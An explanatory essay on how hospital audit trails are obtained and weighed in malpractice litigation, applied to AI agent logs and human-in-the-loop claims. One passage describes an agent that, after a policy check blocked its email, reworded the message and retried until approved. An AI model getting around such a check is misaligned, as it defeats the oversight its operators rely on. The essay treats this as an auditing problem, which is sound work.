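# Health record audit trails in court, and what they show about AI agent logs as evidence

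## What audit trails and agent logs record, and how they become evidence

An electronic health record is a patient's chart stored in a database, with notes, test results, orders and prescriptions that doctors, nurses and clerks open from many screens. The software also keeps an audit trail, an automatic record of who opened, changed or signed the chart, and when. Hospitals keep these trails for security, to tell whether anyone has looked at a chart or altered it without permission. Lawyers for injured patients want them as evidence in disputes such as whether a doctor saw a test result. *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two* (Levitt, 2017), an article of advice to hospitals, dates the lawyers' interest to about 2012. Such disputes used to depend on the doctor's memory and on whether a jury believed it. An audit trail may show, to the second, when the doctor's account opened the result, or it may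 contain no such entry.

The same kind of dispute can arise over an AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools. Organisations that use agents often make a human-in-the-loop claim, which says that a person reviews or approves what a software system does before it takes effect. If the agent then does harm, much of the evidence for the claim will be in a log. Courts have heard disputes about health record logs for more than a decade and have far less experience with agent logs, so the medical disputes are a reasonable guide to how disputes over agent logs may go.

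### The contents of an audit trail

In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a New York trial court (Supreme Court, Monroe County) took its description of an audit trail from a legal handbook. According to that description, the trail shows who opened a patient's record, when and from where, and whether that person viewed the record, wrote a note or edited one. It may also show how long the record stayed open. The court classed this information as metadata, which is data about a record, such as its author and time of creation, that the record itself does not display. Ottenwess (2018), in *Medical Records Law in Michigan*, adds printing, deleting, downloading and exporting to the list of logged actions, and notes that the logged location can be a specific terminal.

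Standards bodies have tried to set a minimum for what each entry records. ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, requires an entry to identify at least the user, the patient, the function performed (such as reading or updating) and the date and time. The American counterpart, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs* (2018), also includes location, and it covers simple viewing as well as changes. A paper chart shows the handwriting of people who wrote in it but doesn't record who only read it.

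An audit trail may not include on-screen warnings, which are not among ISO's four minimum elements. Many record systems do store which warnings appeared and whether the user chose an override, a logged act of proceeding despite a software warning or restriction. But they may store this data in a different table from the record of who opened what, so a lawyer who asks only for "the audit trail" may not get it.

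Products also differ in what they record. Levitt describes a non-medical lawsuit over when an engineer had changed some computer-aided drawings. The drawing software stored only the date of creation and the date of the last change. Levitt warns that some health record systems might be built the same way, and most hospitals run several programs from several vendors, along with medical devices that have their own logs.

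### Who must keep one

In the United States the basic duty comes from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 law. It applies to insurers, to most health care providers and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. The provision on audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b), is one sentence long. As it stands in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, it requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. It lists no fields and sets no period for keeping the log. (Anyone who follows the citation in *Gilbert* will land in the wrong place, since the opinion gives title 42 of the regulations instead of title 45.)

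A rewrite of the Security Rule has been pending since January 2025. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm DWT, reported that the health department had moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project under "long term actions". The current text therefore still applies. If the rewrite takes effect as proposed, the familiar citation to paragraph (b) will refer to encryption instead, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) from the EHR Association, which represents makers of record software.

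New York goes further for its hospitals. *Section 405.10* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires hospitals to have an audit capability that tracks user access. Each electronic entry, order or authentication must carry its date, time, category of practitioner, mode of transmission and point of origin. Hospitals must keep medical records for at least six years after discharge, and longer for children. The section does not say whether the access log is part of the medical record they must keep, so if a log is missing, the parties can dispute whether the hospital had to keep it.

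The most detailed requirements apply to the software rather than the hospital. Developers who want federal certification must meet the criterion in *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), from the government's health IT office. Logging must be on by default, and if the product allows it to be switched off, only a limited set of users may be able to do so. The product itself must be unable to change, overwrite or delete entries. It must also be able to detect that someone has altered the log, which makes it a tamper-evident log. eCFR's *§ 170.210 Standards for health information technology to protect electronic health information* requires the content to follow the ASTM standard, with times from a synchronized clock.

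The handbook that the *Gilbert* court quoted says that nobody can erase an audit trail or escape it. The federal criterion supports a weaker claim. It allows for a log that a few people can disable, and its ban on deletion covers only what the certified product can do, not what an administrator can do by reaching the database with other tools. Detection is supposed to catch that administrator. But since September 2017, developers have satisfied the criterion by attesting that their products conform, and the certifying body checks only that they have attested. A certificate is therefore some evidence of how a product was designed, but little evidence of whether a particular hospital's log was running and intact on a given night.

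The health department proposed removing the audit log criterion in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, as part of a plan to shrink the certification programme. The final rule cut 14 of 60 criteria in October 2026, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The department kept every privacy and security requirement, which would include the audit log criterion, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

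### An agent's log entry beside a chart entry

An AI agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes its actions to tools and usually writes its log. The harness may also show an approval prompt, where a person can allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. The two entries below are invented, but their fields are typical.

| | Health record audit trail | AI agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Who | User jmorris, attending physician | Agent frontdesk-2, working for user jmorris |
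| When | 4 March, 14:07:31 | 4 March, 14:07:22 |
| Where | Workstation ED-12 | Session 88213 |
| Instruction | (no such field) | "Send Ms Ortega her scan report" |
| Action | View | Tool called: send_email |
| Details | Patient 004417, CT report | Arguments: recipient's address, subject line, one attachment |
| Result | Report open for 9 seconds | Sent, with a message number |
| Warning or approval | No warning | Prompt at 14:07:22; jmorris chose "allow" at 14:07:24 |

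An agent's log entry is in some ways richer than an entry in a health record audit trail, because it records what the person asked for as well as what the agent did. It is also much less standardized, since outside special regimes such as the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act, its contents depend largely on whoever built the software that runs the agent.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by computer scientists, examines what happens when log fields are missing. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, nobody can reconstruct the action. Similarly, without the arguments in the right-hand column above, the entry would still show an email and an approval, but not whose scan went to which address.

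Missing steps do as much damage as missing fields. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows that an agent looked up customer records and sent an email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded the message and tried again, and a person approved the new version. An auditor who has only this log cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a successful attempt to get around the rules. Nian and colleagues report that retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are among the things current tools most often leave out.

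The paper also states the general point formally. In its notation, π is a rule that a machine could check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Deciding whether someone kept the rule requires certain fields, here at least a record of the approval. If one of those fields is absent from every step of the log L that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, which means "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Adding more entries with the same fields would not change the result. The paper concedes that this is not a deep theorem. It still matters for human-in-the-loop claims, because whoever chose the log's fields, perhaps years before any dispute, also chose which parts of the claim anyone could later test.

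When an agent works inside a health record system, its own log and the hospital's audit trail may both record the same event. The health IT office's guidance, also titled *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, allows a "user" in the audit trail to be a software program. An independent record is a record of the same events written by a system that the party under scrutiny does not control, so the hospital's trail would be independent if a patient sued the agent's vendor, but not if the patient sued the hospital.

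### From log to evidence

Most malpractice cases are heard in state courts under state rules. Many states have modelled their rules on the federal ones, as Michigan did in 2009 for electronic documents, so the federal sequence is a fair guide to state procedure.

A patient who wants the audit trail usually has to get it through a lawsuit. HIPAA gives patients a right to their health information, but Ottenwess argues that this right does not cover the audit trail, because the trail exists for security and is arguably not part of the patient's care. In 2011 the health department proposed an "access report" that would have shown patients who had opened their records. Providers objected to the cost, an advisory committee concluded that audit logs are hard to turn into reports a layperson can follow, and as of 2018 the proposal had made no progress.

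Discovery is the pre-trial stage in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may demand anything unprivileged that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Rule 34 lets the party specify the form in which data is produced, including the format the other side ordinarily uses. The form can matter a good deal, because a printout may omit columns that the database holds. The objection that producing records is too burdensome is fairly weak for one patient's trail over a few days. It could be stronger for agent logs, because someone who wants to show that an organisation's reviewers approved everything would need thousands of entries, most of them about other people.

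The party offering a log must then authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what that party says it is. For the output of a computer system, one accepted way is to describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result. That used to mean bringing a witness to court. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a written certification from a qualified person instead, provided that the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. The certification covers only authenticity, and an authentic log can still be wrong. The reliability of machine evidence was the central problem in a Welsh prosecution over hospital glucose meters.

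A record must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which bars using a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The organisation must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate must show all this. The record is then admissible unless the opponent shows that its source, or the way it was prepared, makes it untrustworthy.

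A doctor's note fits this exception easily. An audit trail may not need it, because the federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person, and many courts hold that an entry a computer generates on its own is not a person's statement. Agent logs contain both a person's words, such as the user's instructions, and machine output, such as time stamps. They can also contain a model's written summaries of its own work, which read like testimony though no person wrote them, and a judge might not treat these like time stamps.

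Even after a court admits a log, someone has to explain what it means. The raw entries are often codes, and it may be unclear whether "view" means that a user clicked on a report or that the report appeared as part of a summary page. The explanation may come from the hospital's records staff, the vendor, or an outside expert under Rule 702, who must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Levitt advises hospitals to have the doctor and the doctor's lawyer study the log before the doctor testifies, since the testimony may otherwise contradict it. This is sensible advice for the defence, but it also means that the log may shape the doctor's memory of the event before the doctor testifies.

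Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence, such as a log, that a party had a duty to keep. The duty ordinarily begins when the party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the civil rules applies to lost electronic data if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and no other source can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. Heavier penalties, such as dismissal or default judgment, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The same finding is required for an adverse inference instruction, which lets jurors assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Some states also allow that instruction for careless loss.

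The timing of a deletion therefore matters as much as the motive. A company that routinely deletes agent logs after thirty days and first learns of a complaint on day forty has probably not committed spoliation, unless some other law required it to keep the logs.

### The facts inside a human-in-the-loop claim

"A clinician reviewed the recommendation" sounds like a single fact. It bundles together at least six, and a log bears on them very unevenly.

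| Fact | Does a log normally record it? |
|---|---|
| Available: the information was in the system before the decision | Yes, through the time of its creation or arrival |
| Displayed: the software put it on the person's screen | Sometimes, depending on the product |
| Opened: someone took an action to open it | Usually, as an action by a user account |
| Read: that person read it | No, though time on screen can set a limit |
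| Understood: the person grasped what it meant for the decision | No |
| Able to change the outcome: the person could still have stopped or altered the result | In part, through the order of events and the account's permissions |

Even the entries marked "yes" need some care, because a log shows which account opened a record, and further evidence is needed to show who was using the account. The Security Rule requires unique user names for that reason. Automatic logoff, which stops people from working in a session a colleague left open, is only "addressable", so an organisation may adopt an alternative or document why the measure is unreasonable for it. New York has each user certify in writing that their identifier is confidential, but these measures help little if staff on a busy ward share a login.

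A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log doesn't show that a doctor opened a result, the doctor may still have heard it by telephone or read it over a nurse's shoulder. The *Gilbert* court accepted that a trail cannot account for what a physician does away from the record. Levitt still expects lawyers to argue that no entry means the doctor never looked, and in a well-kept system that is a good argument. Nian and colleagues find the same problem in agent logs, where a gap may mean that a step never happened or that nothing recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might help, but they treat the problem as open.

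Logs are more useful for disproving a claim that someone read a record than for proving it. A reviewer who had a forty-page history open for only nine seconds could not have read all of it in that session. Nine seconds is long enough to read a two-line laboratory result, but the log cannot establish that the reviewer read it. A reviewer who knows that viewing time is logged can also inflate it by leaving the page open.

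Evidence that someone understood the information they opened has to come from testimony, a note giving reasons, or a later action that makes sense only if they had taken the information in. If a doctor opens a potassium result and changes the dose two minutes later, the change is fairly good evidence that they understood the result. A doctor who leaves the dose unchanged may also have understood the result and judged the dose correct.

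The reviewer's power to change the outcome gets the least attention of the six, although a human-in-the-loop claim means little without it. Time stamps can show whether the approval came before the action took effect. Permissions can show whether the account had authority to refuse, and certified health record software must log changes to permissions. Neither shows whether the reviewer had enough time or would have been penalized at work for refusing. A long run of approvals with no refusals looks suspicious, but it would also occur if every proposal had been sound. Telling those cases apart requires knowing how many proposals were bad, which an approval log does not normally record.

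## Gilbert v. Highland Hospital: did a doctor open the chart?

On November 26, 2013, Cynthia Gilbert came to the emergency department of Highland Hospital in Rochester, New York, with severe abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. She told the staff she had a history of bowel obstructions. After five or six hours, the hospital sent her home with a diagnosis of constipation. She collapsed and died the next day. The autopsy found a volvulus, a twist in the intestine, which had killed part of the small bowel and perforated it. Her estate sued, alleging that no medical doctor had seen or evaluated her, and that the hospital was negligent in not requiring a doctor to do so before a patient in her condition left.

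The chart that the hospital produced in discovery did not show whether the attending physician, the senior doctor in the emergency department, had ever reviewed Gilbert's record and the plan for her care. The estate therefore asked for the audit trail, and the hospital objected. Judge Daniel Doyle of the Supreme Court, Monroe County, heard argument, inspected the log in private and in March 2016 ordered the hospital to produce it within 30 days. Doyle never said what was in the log, so we can't tell from the decision whether a doctor had opened the chart.

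### The hospital's objections

The hospital first argued that the log was irrelevant. In New York, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a material fact more or less probable. Doyle held that the log met this test, given the allegation that no doctor had seen or evaluated Gilbert. The log is imperfect evidence of that because it only records an account opening her chart. A doctor can examine a patient without using the computer, or read the chart without seeing the patient. Still, seeing a patient and opening the chart tend to go together, which is enough to meet New York's test.

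The hospital's next objection was stronger. New York's discovery statute covers matter that is "material and necessary" to a case, and the hospital said the log was neither because it would capture only the attending's work in the electronic record. Doyle conceded that the log was incomplete. But it would show whether the attending had opened and viewed the record, and the estate might want to question the doctor about that under oath. New York precedent requires only that a party want the information in good faith for possible use as evidence or in cross-examination, so the concession did not weaken the estate's discovery request. It could hurt the estate at trial, where jurors could fairly give the log less weight because of its gaps.

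The hospital also called the request a "fishing expedition", meaning a demand made in the hope of finding something useful. Doyle answered that the estate had asked for one named document for one purpose, to measure how involved the attending had been. The estate also knew that the document existed, because federal and state law required the hospital to keep it. Someone seeking an AI agent's log could not make that last argument where no law requires anyone to keep one.

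The hospital's final objection relied on *Vargas v. Lee*. In that case, a Brooklyn trial court refused in 2015 to order an audit trail produced because the plaintiff had not adequately challenged the authenticity of the medical records. An appeals court later sided with the plaintiff. The hospital argued that Gilbert's estate should lose for the reason the trial court gave, since the estate had not claimed that her chart was forged.

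### The two grounds from Aguilar

The rule that the Vargas court applied came partly from *Aguilar v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. More than thirty Latino plaintiffs said that immigration agents had searched their homes unlawfully, and they wanted the metadata behind the agency's emails and other files. The federal magistrate judge, Maas (2008), distinguished system metadata, such as authorship and dates, from the edits and formulas hidden inside a file. Maas wrote that system metadata is usually irrelevant, but becomes relevant if someone questions whether a document is authentic or if "who received what information and when" matters to a claim or defence. Maas took that phrase from a 2006 federal ruling in Illinois.

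The Vargas court had dealt with authenticity, but Doyle decided *Gilbert* on the other ground, which depends only on what the parties dispute. Here they disputed whether the attending had looked at Gilbert's record before she went home. The estate's position was that the chart was genuine but did not record this. If patients could obtain the log only by challenging a chart's authenticity, they would have to cast doubt on a chart that might be genuine, and do so without the log, which is often the best evidence of tampering.

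*Aguilar* offers more support for this result than Doyle used. Maas observed that metadata may add little to a word-processing file but is often critical to understanding a database. An electronic health record is a database. Maas also noted that the second edition of the Sedona Principles, a set of guidelines on electronic evidence, had dropped the presumption against producing metadata. The *Vargas* court cited that edition when it refused to order production.

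The same ground would apply to a dispute over whether a person reviewed an AI agent's proposal, because that dispute is also about who received what and when.

### "No one can escape the audit trail"

This line, from the handbook Doyle quoted, fits poorly with the concession about work done away from the record. Emergency physicians do a great deal of such work. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency physicians for one shift each in 2019. The physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift on the computer, 26.9% with patients, 15.9% talking with staff and 9.5% on the phone. If a colleague had described Gilbert's symptoms to the attending in a corridor, the conversation would have left no entry.

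The log can also name the wrong person. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues used an online survey to ask medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a password. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents. The survey was in Hebrew, and the respondents were volunteers from some 2,500 people who may have seen it, so the true rate could be quite different. It also measured whether sharing had ever happened, not what proportion of log entries name the wrong person. But a witness may not volunteer that staff share log-ins. In the hospital interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing them, while five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened.

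An audit log does not always name the person who read a chart. It may record who printed the chart, but not who picked up the paper. *Nurses' perceptions, acceptance, and use of a novel in-room pediatric ICU technology* describes a children's hospital that put a 42-inch touch screen in every intensive care room. The screens displayed laboratory results and medications from the record and did not require repeated log-ins, so a doctor could read them without being named in the log.

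Emergency departments have a more ordinary version of this, the track board, a dashboard of all current patients. Physicians can use it to follow results for several patients at once (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024, *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*). *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study of three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system, had to exclude track board use because the log did not tie some of it to particular patients. An earlier study of the same physicians had found that they spent a median of 60 minutes on the board per eight-hour shift. A lawyer who obtains only one patient's audit trail could also miss this activity.

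Screens left open cause the opposite error, making it look as if someone was using the record when nobody was. A fairer version of the handbook's sentence would be that people cannot open a chart under their own account without leaving an entry, provided the log is working.

### Logs compared with direct observation

Researchers have checked logs against observation, mostly to learn how much of doctors' time the computer takes up. In *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021) compared logs with screen recordings for 31 clinicians at a Stanford children's hospital, over 91 clinician-days. Total time logged in matched closely, with a median of 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings. The correlation was 0.98, and the two totals were within 15 minutes of each other on 83.5% of days. But the clinicians were inactive for 24%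 of the time they were logged in. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted inactivity only if it lasted until the screen locked, which took 5 to 15 minutes.

Removing the idle time using the log alone worked much less well. Sinha and colleagues counted at most one minute per entry, assuming that a clinician who produced no new entry within that minute had stopped working. This gave a median of 10 active minutes a day, compared with 47 in the recordings. Someone reading a long note may generate no entries for several minutes, so a rule like this probably discards much real reading time.

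Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* treats gaps of up to five minutes as continuous use. At the Stanford hospital, reports from Epic, which makes the record software, used a threshold of five seconds. If a doctor opens a CT report and the next entry comes four minutes later, the five-minute rule counts four minutes on the report and the one-minute rule counts one. Two opposing experts could therefore reach different answers from the same log and each cite a published method. Many researchers don't state their rule. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review, found 58 articles that measured active use, and only 34 of them described or cited a definition.

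People can also misinterpret an entry. In *Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) sorted log events into categories such as chart review and order entry, then had a medical student watch 14 family doctors for 63 hours. The observations showed that 5.9% of the category assignments were wrong, because events classed as order entry were really billing. A lawyer working from raw event codes could make the same mistake. Arndt and colleagues also couldn't tell from the log whether a doctor was using an open record or examining the patient beside it.

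*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) reports the smallest error. Across 101 observed visits to nine primary care doctors, times derived from the log differed from observed times by less than 0.8 minutes. But a doctor who walks into the examination room creates no log entry, and Yan and colleagues filled such "black holes" with values drawn from the observations. They then revised their algorithms after examining the visits where the two sources disagreed most. The reported error therefore measures the accuracy of the log combined with a model fitted to the same visits, while a court would have only the log.

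Rotenstein and Molina find another comparison reassuring. Iscoe and colleagues used logs to estimate 6.82 minutes of record use per emergency patient, close to the 6.5 minutes an earlier study found by direct observation. This is good evidence that logs work for measuring workload. It is weaker evidence that any single entry is accurate, because individual errors can cancel out in an average, and a malpractice case may depend on one entry.

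None of these comparisons tested whether the clinician read what was on the screen. Eye tracking can get closer. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* describes earlier work that used gaze patterns to identify which parts of a record clinicians read fully and which they overlooked. Hospitals are unlikely to track their doctors' eyes on every shift, but screen recordings are more practical, and software can now help to interpret them. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues built a model that classified time by task with 94% accuracy. The Stanford hospital was already making such recordings for technical support, but it kept them for 14 days, and few bereaved families will have hired a lawyer within that time.

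### Forty seconds before discharge

Suppose a patient like Gilbert, with abdominal pain and a history of bowel obstructions, goes home at 7 p.m., and the log contains these invented entries.

| Time | Account | Workstation | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:56:20 | rlee, attending physician | ED-07 | Chart opened |
| 18:56:27 | rlee | ED-07 | Triage note viewed |
| 18:56:49 | rlee | ED-07 | Blood results viewed |
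| 18:57:00 | rlee | ED-07 | Chart closed |
| 19:00:00 | tgrant, physician assistant | ED-03 | Discharge completed |

If the log is authentic and its clock is right, it proves that someone using the attending's account opened the triage note and the blood results before the discharge. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read about 90 words in 22 seconds, so the user could have finished the triage note only if it was short. If the log reliably records each document viewed, nobody used this session to read the notes from the earlier obstructions.

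The timing suggests that the attending was checking the case before the patient left. Forty seconds is fairly normal for such a review, though a juror may find it shockingly short. Iscoe and colleagues found that attending emergency physicians spent a median of 63 seconds per patient reviewing the record, and that in the middle half of visits the review took from about 17 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes. The hospital's lawyer would want the jury to hear those figures. The estate's lawyer could reply that a normal review may still be inadequate, and that Iscoe and colleagues thought a proper one might take longer than the median. Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, also note that people who skim understand less than people who read carefully.

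The entries don't show how carefully the attending considered the case, which is what the estate most wants to know. Perhaps the physician assistant had described the patient in detail, and the attending had asked about the old obstructions and then spent the 40 seconds confirming the blood results. Or perhaps the attending clicked through two screens so that the discharge could go ahead. Either would produce exactly this log. To choose between them, a jury would need testimony from the assistant or a note made at the time. It would also help to know whether the attending was at ED-07. If other evidence puts the attending in another part of the hospital at 18:56, someone else was probably using the account.

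The logs from the attending's other discharges that evening could also be useful evidence. If the same account opened every chart for about 40 seconds just before discharge, however sick the patient, opening the chart would look like a routine click. A hospital could produce that pattern deliberately by telling attendings to open each chart before a patient leaves, and the entry would then no longer help identify the patients a doctor had actually thought about. The other logs may also be hard to obtain, because a judge who readily orders production of one dead patient's log may hesitate to order production of the logs of thirty living patients.

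## Vargas v. Lee and Harms v. Lewis: getting the log, and logs said to be gone

Jose Vargas needed two motions and an appeal to get an order for his log, while Gilbert's estate needed only one motion. The hospital in *Gilbert* had relied on Vargas's early defeat. Vargas had foot surgery at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center on May 1, 2012. The surgery was to correct a congenital clubfoot, according to Leddy (2019) in *Hospital can't dodge patient's audit trail request, says New York appellate court*. Swelling, infection and gangrene followed, and he lost the leg from the knee down. He sued, alleging that the staff had been too slow to diagnose and treat the complications, and asked for the audit trail from May 1 to May 17, the last day of his care there.

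In June 2015 the trial court refused to order the hospital to hand over the log. It classed the log as metadata, which it would order only for good cause, and held that Vargas had not shown "the necessity and utility" of producing it. But it let him try again with better evidence. He found some that December, when his lawyers attempted a deposition (questioning a witness under oath before trial) and learned that the hospital had held back parts of his chart after telling them they had all of it. The hospital then handed over more than 1,400 pages, insisted that this was everything, and called the log duplicative. In August 2016 the court again refused to order the log.

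The New York Appellate Division's *Vargas v Lee* (2019) reversed that refusal, almost seven years after the operation. The court held that a patient has to show only that the log is "reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence", and rejected any higher threshold. It quoted the state's highest court, which had said that people usually can't prove what is in material they haven't received. Vargas met the test because the log was directly relevant to his care after the surgery and would let his lawyers check whether the chart they eventually received was complete and unaltered. The hospital then had to justify withholding the log. Its vice president of information technology had sworn that compiling it would be "time-consuming", but the court found this conclusory.

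### A stricter test in Manhattan

The Appellate Division has four departments, each covering a region, and trial judges follow the rulings of their own department. *Vargas* came from the department that covers Brooklyn. Judges in Manhattan, which is in a different department, have followed a case that Iesha Punter brought against the city's public hospitals.

In April 2019, Justice George Silver refused to order an audit trail for Punter, relying on the *Vargas* trial ruling, which had been reversed three weeks earlier. He required Punter to show, "beyond mere conjecture", that the log held relevant information unavailable from other sources, including the chart and depositions. When Punter pointed out the reversal, Silver kept to his decision in the New York Supreme Court's *Punter v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2019) but gave a different reason. He wrote that Vargas had caught a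 hospital withholding records, and Punter had alleged nothing of the kind. The Manhattan appeals court affirmed in 2021, adding that *Vargas* "did not effect a change in the law".

This reading fits *Vargas* poorly. The withheld records mattered, but the court relied first on the log's relevance to the patient's care and treated the completeness of the chart as a further reason. Under *Punter*, a patient who accepts that the chart is genuine but wants to know whether a doctor opened it, as Gilbert's estate did, may have to question the doctor first and then explain why the answer isn't good enough. Hospitals can fairly reply that nearly every malpractice case is partly about what the staff knew and when, so a test of simple relevance would let nearly every patient who sues get the log.

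Justice John Kelley of the New York Supreme Court, the trial court in Manhattan, applied the *Punter* test three times in 2025. In *Wong v Kaley* (2025), the chart recorded that the defendants had advised Jessica Wong to consider radiation for a meningioma, a type of brain tumour. Neither Wong nor her co-plaintiff remembered the advice, and they doubted the chart. Kelley held that a failure to remember was not enough to get the log. That is sensible, since patients forget a lot of what doctors tell them, but the doctors' depositions, which Kelley wanted first, would also depend on memory. The log might have shown whether someone typed the advice on the day of the visit or much later.

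The patient had more evidence in the New York Supreme Court's *Peck v Chung* (2025). Robert Peck had two copies of a chart from the same doctor, and the later copy lacked at least three office visits and several laboratory results that were in the earlier one. The night before Peck's deposition, the doctor's lawyer sent another note that, unlike the rest, had no electronic signature. Kelley still refused to order the log on April 14. Peck first had to question the doctor and then, for no more than three hours, someone who managed the records system.

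Nine days after that opinion, Kelley replaced the order refusing the log with one requiring the doctor to produce it, according to the New York Supreme Court's decision in *Peck v Chung* (2026). Peck agreed to pay the reasonable expenses.

In the New York Supreme Court case *Banker v Scherl*, Kelley again ordered production in December 2025. The plaintiffs had listed gaps in the chart, conflicting dates, changes made after the "final" time stamp, and a scan that described Sean Banker, a man, as a woman. Kelley found that this went beyond conjecture and quoted the *Vargas* passage on relevance. In practice, a patient in Manhattan who can name particular defects in the chart has a good chance of getting the log, but distrusting the chart is not enough.

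Putting depositions first also means that the patient's lawyer has to question the doctor without the log, while the hospital's lawyers can read it whenever they like and, as Levitt advises, use it to prepare the doctor. This order could still help the patient if a doctor swears to having read a result and the log later suggests otherwise, but a well-prepared doctor is unlikely to make that mistake.

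### The affidavits in Harms

On April 18, 2023, in *Estate of Lasiw v. Pereira*, a New Jersey appeals court quoted the handbook's statement that nobody can erase an audit trail (Messano, 2023). Ten days later, a New York appeals court accepted that some audit trail data was no longer available.

In the New York case, Robert Harms's estate sued TLC Health Network and Lake Shore Health Care Center for malpractice and wrongful death. Florence Harms, the executor, asked for the audit trails in her fourth notice to produce documents. When she didn't receive them, she asked the trial court to strike the defendants' answer, which would have stopped them from contesting liability, or at least order them to produce the trails. The defendants submitted affidavits from their representatives saying, in essence, that the trails were no longer available. The trial judge dismissed her motion in April 2021.

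She lost the appeal too. In *Harms v TLC Health Network*, the department of the New York Appellate Division that covers Buffalo and Rochester found no sign of wilful or bad-faith refusal. Applying the *Punter* test, it found only conjecture that the trails held anything she could not learn elsewhere. It also held that the defendants had substantially complied, because the records they had already produced showed changes to the chart and they had given "reasonable explanations" for the missing data.

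While that appeal was pending, Harms's lawyers deposed several of the defendants' representatives, including some who had signed the affidavits, and asked how the system created, modified and kept its audit trails. The answers contradicted central points in the affidavits and suggested that some of the data might still exist. The witnesses also didn't fully know their employers' retention policies. None of this could affect the 2023 decision, because the appeal court was reviewing the record as it stood in 2021.

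Harms then filed a second motion. She asked for witnesses who knew how the organisations kept their records, the written policies on preserving audit trails, an account of how the defendants had produced the trails, and the trails themselves from the data storage system. A new trial judge granted it in 2025. The defendants appealed, arguing that the 2023 decision had settled the matter. On April 24, 2026, the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld the order in *Harms v Lewis* (2026), because the depositions had changed the evidence.

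The court did not find that anyone had lied, or even that the logs exist. An employee who looked only in the live system can honestly swear that a log is gone when a copy remains in an archive that someone else manages. "Not available" might also mean that the software can't print the data in the form requested. A lawyer can bring out such details by questioning a witness who left them out of an affidavit. The executor succeeded with a second motion, which sought to find out how the storage worked, after a first motion that sought one of the heaviest penalties a court can impose.

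The decision is less helpful to a plaintiff like Gilbert's estate. Citing *Vargas*, the court described audit trails as discoverable where there are "legitimate questions" about whether someone withheld or altered records. Gilbert sued in the same department's territory and made no such allegation. The court didn't say that such questions were the only ground for obtaining a log, so the reasoning in *Gilbert* still stands, but a hospital's lawyer can now argue that it doesn't.

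Courts will still accept an affidavit that nobody has undermined. Three weeks after the second *Harms* ruling, the Manhattan department decided *Howira v. New York City Health and Hospital Corporation* (2026) and upheld a refusal to penalize a public hospital over metadata and audit trails. The hospital had produced logs, explained in an affidavit what they were and how staff had collected them, and sworn that they were the entire record.

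### Who knows what exists

Most doctors and nurses have never seen the logs and don't know what the entries mean, according to OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023), a magazine for lawyers who represent injured people. In the case it describes, the useful witness was the hospital's IT specialist, who explained the abbreviations, listed the other reports the system could generate, and said that each one printed "at the click of a button". The American Association for Justice, a national organisation of plaintiffs' lawyers, advises its members to request the audit system's policies and manuals along with the log. A lawyer can use these to tell whether a report is missing.

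A small medical practice may have no such specialist. In *Peck*, Dr. Susie Chung licensed her record software from CureMD. Under the contract, she owned the health information she entered, but CureMD owned "all files, data, and other material" the program provided. Chung swore that she had twice tried and failed to get the audit material herself. Her lawyers obtained files from CureMD and passed on three PDFs in May 2025. One, 192 pages long, consisted of computer code or random characters. Time stamps were missing or had been replaced by "NULL".

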